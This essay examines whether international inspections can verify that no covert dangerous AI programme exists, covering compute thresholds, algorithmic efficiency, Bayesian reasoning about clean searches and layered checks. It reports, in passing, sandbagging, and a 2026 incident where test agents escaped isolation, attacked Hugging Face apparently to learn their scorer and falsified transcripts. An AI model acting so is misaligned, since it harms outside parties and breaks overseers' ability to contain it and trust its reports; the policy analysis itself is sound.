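# Can international verification show that no dangerous AI programme exists?

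## The question and the terms it needs

Verification means gathering evidence about a state's conduct and judging from it whether the state is keeping an agreement. Governments have long used it for treaties on missiles, chemical weapons and civil nuclear material, and in the last few years researchers have begun to ask whether it could work for artificial intelligence. As with earlier treaties, a state that holds back from building risky AI systems falls behind if its rival only pretends to hold back, so neither has much reason to commit unless it can check on the other. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection but can sustain it only if each can tell when the other has defected.

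In international verification, a verifying state seeks assurance about the conduct of an inspected state. In a reciprocal agreement, each state plays both roles. The two sides may inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, or leave the work to an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. A verifying state can gather some evidence without the inspected state's help, through spying or through its own satellites, sensors and other remote monitoring, which diplomats call national technical means. The rest (records, interviews, site visits) depends on cooperation. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state working alone cannot reliably learn what calculations a rival's data centres perform. They also exclude promises about intentions, since a treaty can be checked only where breaking it leaves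 some trace.

Most verification starts from a declaration, in which a state tells the other parties what it has or does. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing it should include. Suppose a government declares ten computing centres, and inspectors visit all ten and find exactly the machines on the list. The declaration is correct, but if there is an eleventh centre in a disused mine, it is incomplete, and the ten visits will not have revealed the omission. If the agreement forbids the work done in the mine, and the government or a company is trying to hide it, that work is a covert programme.

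Nuclear inspectors learned this distinction from experience. Until the early 1990s, they concentrated on declared material at declared sites (IAEA, 2022). Then undeclared material and activities came to light in some states that had accepted comprehensive inspections, and the agency set out to verify completeness as well. The IAEA (2013) describes checking both as its right and its obligation. Its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reports "no indication" of diverted material or of undeclared production for 74 of the 136 states that had accepted the fullest set of inspection rules. From findings like these, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use. It takes judgement to conclude that there is no hidden programme because inspectors found no sign of one.

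*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to AI and derives four checks. For declared computing, inspectors check that the state did the work it reported and that the rules permit that work. For completeness, they check that no declared centre does unreported work and that no unreported centre exists. If all four checks succeed, no large-scale computing broke the rules, where "large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. However, a state that wants to cheat has to defeat only one check and will pick the weakest, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check detects the violation.

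### Why chips

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems at or beyond the level of the most advanced ones in use. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train a model, a developer runs an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights using text and other data. This usually takes months on thousands of specialised chips. A shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, then shapes how the model behaves. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Recent "reasoning" models do much more calculation during inference than earlier models did.

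"Compute" is the usual word both for the chips and for the amount of calculation they perform, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The amount is a simple product:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds

For example, ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of capacity, would complete about 3 × 10^25 operations in ninety days. Thirty thousand of the same chips would take thirty days to do the same. A compute threshold is an amount on this scale above which a developer must declare a training run or may not carry it out.

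Besides compute, a developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people, which are all harder to track. Data and algorithms are compact and easy to copy, and Harack and colleagues note that it would be difficult to show that nobody has made a copy. They think that monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible. Electricity use can be measured, but nearly everything runs on electricity. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects with a narrow range of uses and come from very few places. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

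Chip accounting compares the number of chips that factories are known to have made with the number that inspectors find in declared places. The difference is an upper limit on how many a state could be hiding, so the more chips inspectors can account for, the smaller any hidden programme has to be. Secret chip production would make this limit unreliable, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge. Governments also fear what a model can do, which compute measures only indirectly, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

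### The reference agreement

What inspectors have to look for depends on what states have promised. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay in War on the Rocks, describes a specific agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips. A state would breach the agreement if it carried out such a run without declaring it or kept the run from being monitored.

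National law in both countries would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and other monitoring data. If the evidence pointed to a breach, the secretariat could request managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that let the inspected state protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The two countries would agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what happens after one.

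Under this agreement, either side may train a model of any size, provided that the other side knows about the run and can monitor it. Daley calls this reciprocal warning and concedes that it is weaker than a cap on capability. "Dangerous programme" here therefore means only an undeclared or unmonitored run above the threshold. A declared run that produced an alarming model would be within the rules. The agreement's value depends heavily on completeness, because a system that misses concealed runs warns only of those a government was willing to announce.

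Daley assumes that both governments want such warning. A government that expected a large and lasting lead would have little reason to warn its rival about it. He also treats the two-country form as a simplification, because other states host chips and rent out computing, so a working regime would need them too. Despite the US-China talks of 2026, no such agreement exists.

### A claim that inspectors could test

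No inspectorate can prove the literal claim that "no dangerous AI programme exists". Daley writes, "We will not prove the negative." The IAEA also considers absolute assurance impossible in its own work, according to its glossary, and seeks "credible assurances" instead.

The agency makes that phrase more specific by attaching quantities to it. In its planning, it uses a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components, which is seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel. These estimates help to determine how quickly inspectors must notice a diversion. The agency can then set a target,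 such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period.

The AI question can take the same form, as a claim that inspectors would have a given probability of detecting a programme of a given kind, above a given size and in a given territory, within a given time. For the reference agreement, with invented figures, the claim might be that if anyone on American or Chinese territory began an undeclared training run of more than 3 × 10^25 operations, inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it within sixty days.

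Officials could test a claim like that by staging a mock evasion and seeing whether the inspectors notice. The invented figures also show that the time available for a response depends on how many chips the violator has. Detection at sixty days would be soon enough to catch the ten thousand chips of the earlier example, which need ninety days, but the thirty thousand chips would have finished a month before. Detection gives timely warning only if it leaves other states time to respond before the violator gains what it sought.

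The percentage describes how well the inspections work if a forbidden programme exists. It does not measure how likely it is that one exists, which also depends on how tempted the state was to cheat. The residual uncertainty is the chance that a violation remains undetected after all the checks. Baker and colleagues give 90 per cent confidence in a state's compliance as an example of a level that a verifying state might deem sufficient. Daley leaves the figures open, asking how large a run the regime must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability, and how inspectors should add up the parts of a run that a developer has spread over several sites.

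### The sceptical argument

Specialists disagree on whether anyone could substantiate such a claim. Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues both think that strong checks on large data centres are achievable if serious technical work is done first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board looked at checks built into AI hardware for use between states, and found estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. The argument for pessimism about verification as a whole has four premises.

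1. Assurance requires ruling out undeclared programmes, not only checking declared ones.
2. A state could hide a programme large enough to be dangerous.
3. One missed programme could do irreversible harm, or win a decisive advantage, before other states respond.
4. The access that would close the gap exposes secrets that rivals will not show.

Therefore, the sceptic concludes, credible assurance is impossible. "Credible assurance" here means the testable claim above, with figures that a wary government would accept.

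The demand for completeness arises because a government that has decided to break the agreement is unlikely to report the run that violates it. Inspectors who check only reported runs are therefore looking where a violation is least likely to be.

Sceptics can take examples of hiding places from Harack and colleagues, who are more hopeful about verification. Harack and colleagues plan for a world where developers can train one large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They consider a developer who splits a big run into a thousand jobs, each too small to attract notice. They also assume that algorithms may improve fast, which would let fewer chips do more. A developer might also rent capacity in a third country, or even use a declared centre, where the same machines can serve commercial products, permitted research and military work.

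The argument that a small gap in verification is intolerable depends on the claim about the stakes. States have accepted unverified treaties before. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, which Harack and colleagues attribute partly to a belief among the great powers that secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. A sceptic replies that AI may be different, and Daley allows that a large enough lead might be both decisive and durable. A finished model is also a file, which its owner can copy any number of times. Daley writes that detecting the training run after that point "provides information, not a warning."

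The obvious remaining remedy is to let inspectors see more. The IAEA has held that nobody can effectively address the completeness problem without a high level of cooperation from the state concerned. For AI, cooperation could mean showing a rival how chips are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. Daley notes that a monitor might also learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Researchers call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and it has caused inspections to fail before. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN inspectors in Iraq because he feared they would expose the security apparatus protecting his regime.

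The argument depends on all four premises. States could tolerate some gap in inspections if any undetected programme had to be small, or if a missed programme would still leave other states time to react. They could accept inspections thorough enough to close the gap if inspectors could confirm compliance and learn nothing else. The sceptic holds that none of these conditions is met for AI.

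## What counts as a dangerous AI programme

The sceptic assumes that people can tell which AI programmes are dangerous. A treaty has to turn that judgement into a rule that picks out the programmes governments fear, based on something an inspector can observe. Negotiators could define a dangerous programme by its purpose, by what the finished model can do (its capability), by the activity under way (such as automating AI research), or by the amount of compute it uses. The reference agreement uses compute, which is the easiest of the four to check but an indirect measure of what worries governments.

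### Purpose

Two existing treaties define what they ban by its purpose. One is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. It contains no list of forbidden germs. In Article I, as published by NTI, states promise never to develop, stockpile or acquire biological agents whose type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A state may therefore grow a strain of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill bombs.

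The Chemical Weapons Convention works in much the same way. Its definitions, as published by its implementing body, the OPCW, treat toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals if the use is unconnected with chemical weapons and does not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare.

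The drafters chose a purpose-based ban because many of the materials have legitimate uses, and banning them outright would have severely damaged medicine and the chemical industry. A purpose-based ban also covers agents that nobody has yet invented.

However, besides intentions, both treaties refer to types and quantities, which leave physical evidence. The chemical convention adds lists of the chemicals subject to verification and sets some figures. For example, a plant can count as a weapons production facility if it makes a chemical that could serve as a weapon and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Plants that can make less than a tonne are exempt. An inspector who finds a plant able to make forty tonnes of such a chemical has strong evidence without knowing what anyone intended.

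AI has no obvious equivalent of the forty tonnes. Running a model does not use it up, and a hospital and a weapons laboratory can both use the same copy of the weights. An inspector who counted copies would learn very little about what they are for.

A programme's aim is poor evidence that it is dangerous unless it is paired with a physical quantity. Evidence of an aim comes mostly from orders, budgets and conversations, which a government can keep secret or falsify, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a biological weapons programme behind civilian institutes. Chips draw power and exchange data in the same way whatever the developer wants the model for.

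A programme's aim can also change. A ministry that trained a model to find flaws in its own software could use it against a rival's software the next day, without changing the model's weights or moving any chips. Inspectors who had correctly judged the model's purpose would have no new evidence that it had changed.

A ban by purpose covers only work that somebody means to use for harm, so in principle it includes almost nothing by mistake. But a wary rival may read hostile intent into ordinary defence work, and a cheat can offer a peaceful justification for almost any general-purpose model. The ban also does not cover work that causes harm unintentionally.

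### Capability

A capability rule would cover any model able to do certain dangerous things, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into well-defended networks. Such a rule comes closest to covering what governments fear. The evidence would come from testing the model, using tests that engineers call evaluations.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, set out three requirements for such a test. Inspectors must know that they are testing the right model, each side must be able to protect its secrets, and the test must measure what it is meant to measure. For the first two, they suggest hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, although they doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The third may be harder to meet. They describe the science of evaluations as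 in its early stages and warn that tests may be unable to measure many important properties even if engineers solve the security problems.

A test is better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot. If a model designs a working attack, it has that capability. If it fails, it may still have the capability, because the testers may have prompted it badly or given it too little time. The developer may also have trained it to underperform, a practice known as sandbagging, which Harack and colleagues list among the open problems of model evaluation. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest operator might recognise the inspectors' questions, or the network address they come from, and fake the answers.

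Timing is also a problem, because inspectors can test only a model that already exists. Baker and colleagues suggest testing at regular intervals during training, which would help if the developer cooperates.

A rule based on capability would class many harmless models as dangerous, because useful and dangerous skills overlap. A model with enough knowledge of viruses to speed up vaccine research may also have enough to be dangerous, and a very good programmer is usually good at finding security holes. The rule's main gap is that it can miss hidden models. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could have a perfect set of tests and still not know about a model they should be testing.

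### Activity

Another option is to regulate what a programme does. The activity that now gets the most attention is the automation of AI research. If AI systems take over improving AI, progress could speed up sharply with little outward sign. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to prepare thresholds at which automated research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, governments would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They say they do not know how much automation will accelerate progress, or whether the benefits of such a policy would outweigh its drawbacks.

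It is hard to say where automated research begins. Automation ranges from a programmer accepting a suggested line of code to a system that does nearly all the research, choosing experiments, running them and deciding what to try next. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require reports on internal models, including any that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and related work. Which models the bill covers would depend heavily on how "materially" is interpreted. The wording also describes an ability, so inspectors applying it would again have to test models.

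An inspector checking the activity itself would need records of which jobs ran on the chips, who or what launched them, and how far staff directed the work. Fist and colleagues report that companies hold much of the best information about research automation and have no legal duty to disclose most of it. A company's own government may therefore know little, and a rival government would normally know less. Automated research could also consist of many small experiments and a lot of inference, which might look much like an ordinary commercial service from outside.

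A ban on automated AI research would cover systems that search for bugs or test safety measures. Exempting them, as Fist and colleagues' approach implies, would require inspectors to distinguish risky research from benign research, which often depends on what the researchers are trying to achieve. The ban would also not cover human researchers who built a dangerous model without automating their research.

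### Compute

A compute threshold ignores all this and counts operations, which inspectors can estimate without reading anyone's mind or testing any model.

The people who propose such thresholds mostly regard them as a stand-in. Scher and Thiergart write that the size of a training run is "sometimes a proxy for risk". They would prefer to restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring an internationally approved safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough), but they think the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough to write that rule.

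The threshold wrongly includes large runs that produce harmless models, and it will include more of them each year if it stays fixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations already, and training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

A threshold based on training compute misses small models that are dangerous. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military application. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the model it copied and needed about 3 per cent of the original's training compute. A state could therefore declare one large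 run, satisfy the inspectors, and then use the resulting model to train specialised models well below the threshold.

### How a threshold ages

Even a well-chosen threshold gets worse with time, because the compute that a given capability requires keeps falling. A simple formula gives the amount:

compute needed after *t* years = original compute ÷ (yearly improvement)^*t*

Suppose governments set the line at 10^26 training operations because models trained with that much compute have begun to alarm them. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer can reach the same capability two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If it improves sixfold a year, the developer needs only about 2.8 × 10^24. Both runs are far below the line, so they would be legal without any declaration.

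For inspectors, the important figure is the number of chips a violator would have to hide. A ninety-day run at the original threshold takes about 32,000 of the chips in the earlier example (10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity). Two years later, the same capability would take about 3,600 chips with threefold annual improvement, or about 900 with sixfold.

Researchers disagree widely about the rate. Epoch AI's review, which gives its author's own views, found estimates from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The author's best guess is 10 times, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which relates models' estimated capabilities to their training compute and release dates, gives a central estimate of about 6 times and a full range from no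 improvement to 50 times.

Researchers disagree partly because they have measured different things. A widely cited paper by Ho and colleagues (2024) found algorithmic progress of about 3 times a year, using models from 2012 to 2023 and counting only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training, and measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability is falling. That rate is more relevant to a treaty, since a violator hiding below an old threshold would mostly be repeating what leading laboratories had already done.

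MIRI takes each level of capability, finds the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute, and draws a line through them. The median of those lines gives an efficiency gain of 16 times a year, and a weighted average gives about 60. Epoch AI's author distrusts this method because each line rests on a handful of models, and some lines have implied absurd rates such as 30,000 times a year. Statistical methods can also rest on weak assumptions. One of the author's own papers assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, and a critic argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

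Researchers also disagree about whether these figures describe a general improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer model designs and found that the newer ones helped far more at large scale. At compute levels typical of 2023, replacing the previous design with the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. At very small scales, total progress over a decade might have been slower than the improvement in hardware. Epoch AI's author derives a rate of 2.23 times a year from this work for runs of about 10^23 operations, but cautions that this is an extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10^18.

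| Improvement per year | Basis for the figure | Operations needed after two years | Chips for a ninety-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | 1 × 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 2.23× | Epoch AI, from the experiments on scale | 2.0 × 10^25 | 6,500 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, as MIRI reports | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
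| 10× | Epoch AI, author's best guess | 1.0 × 10^24 | 320 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |

The last row is only a rough guide. MIRI's author expects a factor of about 20 over the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200, and nobody has shown that nine chips could reproduce a frontier model. But even the more cautious rows make a large difference to inspectors, who would be much more likely to find 32,000 hidden chips than 900.

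The dispute about scale also bears on how quickly the threshold becomes outdated. If the gains come mainly from designs that help most in very large runs, a small covert programme benefits less than the average rate suggests, and the threshold becomes outdated more slowly than the table implies. If they come mainly from better data, which Epoch AI's author thinks accounts for much of the progress, a small programme could benefit a great deal, because data is easy to copy.

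Negotiators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring more ordinary companies and universities under inspection. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing by the number of high-end chips, partly so that the threshold keeps pace as chips improve. This accounts for faster chips but not for better algorithms, and in the sixfold case the worrying run already needs fewer than a thousand chips.

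They conclude that no fixed limit on compute can hold back a capability indefinitely. They think verification should instead focus on the most advanced systems, so that governments understand new capabilities and can build defences before those capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production or compute-intensive experiments with new algorithms. Baker and colleagues describe these restrictions as costly.

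### Four hard cases

The four definitions often give different answers about the same programme. In the table, "activity" means a ban on automating AI research.

| Case | Purpose | Capability | Activity | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military cyber-defence model | Allows it | Catches it | Misses it | Depends on size |
| Dangerous model built for safety research | Allows it | Catches it | Usually misses it | Misses it if small |
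| Permitted model that reasons for longer | Depends on the user | Catches it if testers allow enough time | Catches it only if it automates research | Misses it |
| Harm nobody intended | Misses it | Catches it if tests reveal the danger | Depends on the work | Misses it if the run was legal |

A defence ministry that trains a model to find weaknesses in its own networks has a purpose much like the "protective purposes" that the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. But defenders and attackers both start by finding a weakness, and differ only in whether they then repair it or exploit it. A rule based on capability would therefore ban defensive tools as well as offensive ones, which few governments would accept while they expected attacks from others. A compute threshold avoids having to distinguish military from civilian uses, but it would miss the ministry's model if the ministry had made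 it by giving a declared commercial model a little extra training.

Safety researchers sometimes deliberately build a model with dangerous tendencies to learn how to detect or correct them. Biologists likewise grow pathogens to develop vaccines, and the biological convention accommodates this work partly through its reference to quantities. An AI treaty could allow declared research models under physical conditions, such as a limit on the number of copies and no connection to outside networks. Baker and colleagues think that security features in chips, or devices that monitor the traffic between chips, might allow inspectors to confirm that a model has stayed contained. Inspectors would then not need to judge the researchers' motives.

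Longer reasoning is a harder case because the model itself does not change. A developer could train a model legally, then later let it work on each problem for an hour instead of a minute, or run many copies together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such methods improve what a model can do after training. A threshold on training compute does not account for these improvements.

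Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover inference as well. Counting operations during inference would bring in every large commercial service, since answering customers' questions is also inference. It could still miss serious dangers. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may not need to run at large scale to be dangerous.

The fourth case has already happened. In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*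 (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's purpose was to test its models, which would be lawful under almost any treaty. The agents' purpose is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to their test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to find out how the automated scorer worked.

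METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and how they reasoned, far more than a rival state's inspectors could expect to see. But they had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Any rule that depends on activity records could face the same problem.

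The other definitions would have done little better. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was comparable in scale to another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a compute threshold would probably have treated the two alike. A ban on automating AI research would not obviously have covered a hacking test. A capability rule comes closest, but testing one agent alone would have understated the danger. OpenAI found that the agents driving the incident used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning and, by pooling their work, could do much more than any of them could have done alone. The break-in also happened while OpenAI was measuring capability, so a rule based on the results would have applied too late to prevent it.

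### What compliance would prove

Inspectors might therefore confirm that a state has fully complied with a rule while the danger that led to the rule remains. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own proposals. Even if inspectors can show that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, or scored below a certain mark on a risk test, someone must separately establish that the rule addresses the original concern. Where no rule can target the danger precisely, Baker and colleagues suggest setting cautious thresholds and reassessing them periodically.

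A treaty can use more than one definition of a dangerous programme. For declared models, inspectors could use capability tests, because they know that the models exist and can demand access. But they have to find a hidden programme before they can test its models or question its staff about their aims, and from outside they can look mainly for physical signs such as chips, buildings and electricity use. This is the best argument for using a compute threshold to decide which work must be declared, despite the measure's faults. The parties would need to agree at the outset how often to revise the threshold, since a government that was quietly benefiting from an outdated one would have little reason to help lower it.

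## Why absence is harder to show than presence

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by using it in front of witnesses. Harack and colleagues point out that the established way to prove possession of a nuclear weapon is to detonate one. A state that lacks the capability has nothing comparable to display. If it shows a rival a weak model, the rival may suspect that a stronger one exists elsewhere.

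Harack and colleagues call this the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims, and it applies to more than capabilities. A government can credibly describe what one research team does, but it will struggle to show that no other team is doing forbidden work. It can point to laws against covert training runs, and to cases in which it enforced them, but may still be unable to show that it has not secretly ordered someone to break them. Even a government that complies fully may therefore fail to convince anyone.

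### What "you can't prove a negative" could mean

People often explain the difficulty by saying that you can't prove a negative. They may mean that a negative statement can't be proved at all, that it can't be proved with certainty, or that supporting one takes a lot of evidence. Standage (2011), in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, switches between these meanings. He considers it impossible to prove that a technology does no harm, or that there are no black swans, and adds that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". If that were strictly true, an inspection that found nothing would be no evidence that a programme doesn't exist.

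It is a mistake to say that nobody can prove a negative at all. The philosopher Steven Hales (2005), in *You Can Prove a Negative*, calls the belief "flatly, 100% wrong", and includes weapons of mass destruction in Iraq among the usual examples. In a later version for Skeptic magazine, he notes that anyone can rewrite a positive statement as a negative one. Whoever proves that a thing exists has also proved that it is not non-existent. He also gives a logically valid argument that unicorns never existed: if they had, there would be evidence in the fossil record, and there is none. An inspector can argue in the same way:

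1. If the state had carried out a large undeclared training run, inspectors would have found signs of it.
2. Inspectors found no signs.
3. Therefore the state did not carry out such a run.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. In practice, the weak premise is usually the claim that inspectors would have found something if a programme existed.

Inspectors cannot prove a negative with certainty, but the same is true of positive claims because, as Hales observes, reasoning from past observations never gives certainty. "All swans are white" is a positive statement, and it looked well supported until people found black swans in Australia. An inspector who confirms that a declared centre holds the declared chips also relies on fallible evidence, because someone could have altered the chips. A government that insisted on certainty would therefore have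 to reject checks on declared sites as well. Governments have signed treaties without certainty. Testifying in 1988 about a missile treaty with the Soviet Union, US Secretary of State George Shultz said, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" (quoted by Harack and colleagues).

Absence is harder to show than presence mainly because it takes much more searching. One example is enough to show that hidden data centres exist, but to show that there are none, inspectors have to cover every place where one could be. They could settle the matter for a single building by searching it room by room, but a country has a great many buildings, and the smaller the data centre, the more of them could hold it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's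 H100 chips. For centres above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 such chips, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. These figures cover only buildings already known to be data centres, and millions of ordinary commercial customers also use electricity on that smaller scale.

### When finding nothing is evidence

The more likely a search is to find something that exists, the stronger the evidence of absence when it finds nothing. Koopmanschap and Barten describe software designed to recognise data centres in satellite images. In the available sample, it recognised every centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. If it scanned a region and flagged nothing, that would be good evidence that the region had no large centre in plain view, but almost no evidence about small ones.

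Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability of a violation before the search, which is called the prior, and let *d* be the chance that the search would detect a violation if there were one. Suppose for now that the search never raises a false alarm. Then:

probability of a violation after a clean search = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

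Suppose the verifying state begins with a 20 per cent suspicion that another state is cheating. Out of 100 states under the same suspicion, 20 are cheating and 80 are not. A search that detects half of all violations misses 10 of the cheats, so 90 states pass and 10 of those are cheating. Passing this search therefore lowers the suspicion from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. A search that detects 90 per cent of violations misses only 2 cheats, so 82 states pass and the suspicion falls to 2.4 per cent.

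The philosopher Elliott Sober measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two rival hypotheses. Passing a search is stronger evidence of compliance if a compliant state is ten times as likely to pass as a cheating one than if it is only twice as likely. A clean result is always some evidence of compliance if the search had any chance of finding a prohibited programme, though it may be very weak evidence.

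All these inputs are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works. Nobody has measured how likely a given government is to run a covert AI programme, and even people who model the question closely disagree. In *additional research for plan a*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that many of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that it still has substantial uncertainty. The choice of prior matters a great deal:

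| Suspicion before the search | After a clean search that detects 50% | After a clean search that detects 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 33% | 9.1% |

Two officials could therefore read the same clean report, agree on how good the inspectors are, and still disagree about whether the rival is cheating. More inspections would narrow their disagreement, provided they were good enough to detect cheating if it were happening.

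The detection rate is also hard to estimate, because the people hiding the programme can respond to the search. Harack and colleagues plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, who follows the rules only where breaking them might be discovered. If such an adversary knew about the satellite software, they would build below 10 megawatts. The formula should use the chance of catching someone who has studied the inspectors' methods, which may be far lower than the rate in a trial on ordinary buildings.

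Strong inspections can also lower the prior probability that a state is cheating. Harack and colleagues say that one purpose of verification is to deter states from even considering a violation. If a government expects inspectors to catch it, it has less reason to cheat, and a rival has less reason to suspect it before the search begins. But the few governments that cheat anyway will tend to be those that think they can evade the inspectors.

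### What layers add

If no single search is good enough, a verifying state can use several. Baker and colleagues propose six layers for checking large-scale computing: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They call these layers "largely independent" and think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself.

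The four checks described at the start cover different ways of cheating, so a cheat can pick whichever way is checked most weakly. Layers are several checks on the same way of cheating, and a cheat has to get past all of them to avoid detection.

Suppose that three layers of verification each detect half of all violations, independently of one another. The chance that all three miss a violation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If the probability of a violation was 20 per cent before the checks, a clean result from all three lowers it to 3.0 per cent, so three mediocre checks do almost as well as one excellent check.

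Independence is a strong assumption, however. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, while interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie undetected. A small, committed and well-rehearsed staff could defeat both. A network device and a power sensor would both miss work that the operator had moved to chips with neither. Intelligence officers might also use the same false declaration that misled the inspectors to decide where to look.

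Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that one such cause defeats all three layers, and that otherwise they work independently as before. The chance that they all miss becomes 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.125), or 30 per cent, and the doubt that remains after a clean result rises from 3.0 to 7.0 per cent. Adding layers that share the same weakness helps less and less:

| Checks, each detecting 50% | Chance that all miss | Chance of a violation after a clean result |
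|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 11% |
| Three, independent | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| Three, with a 20% chance of common failure | 30% | 7.0% |
| Five, with a 20% chance of common failure | 22.5% | 5.3% |
| Any number, with a 20% chance of common failure | at least 20% | at least 4.8% |
| Three, with a 10% chance of common failure | 21% | 5.0% |

In this example, the verifying state gains more by halving the chance that a shared weakness defeats every layer than by adding two more layers. Adding layers cannot bring the doubt below 4.8 per cent while that weakness remains.

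If engineers test each layer of a verification system separately, they learn how often each one fails but not how often they all fail together. To learn that, they need to run mock evasions against the whole system. Daley proposes tests with threat models agreed in advance, independent replication and confidence intervals, which could provide at least some of the missing numbers. But a test can include only those ways for the layers to fail together that somebody has thought of.

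### False alarms

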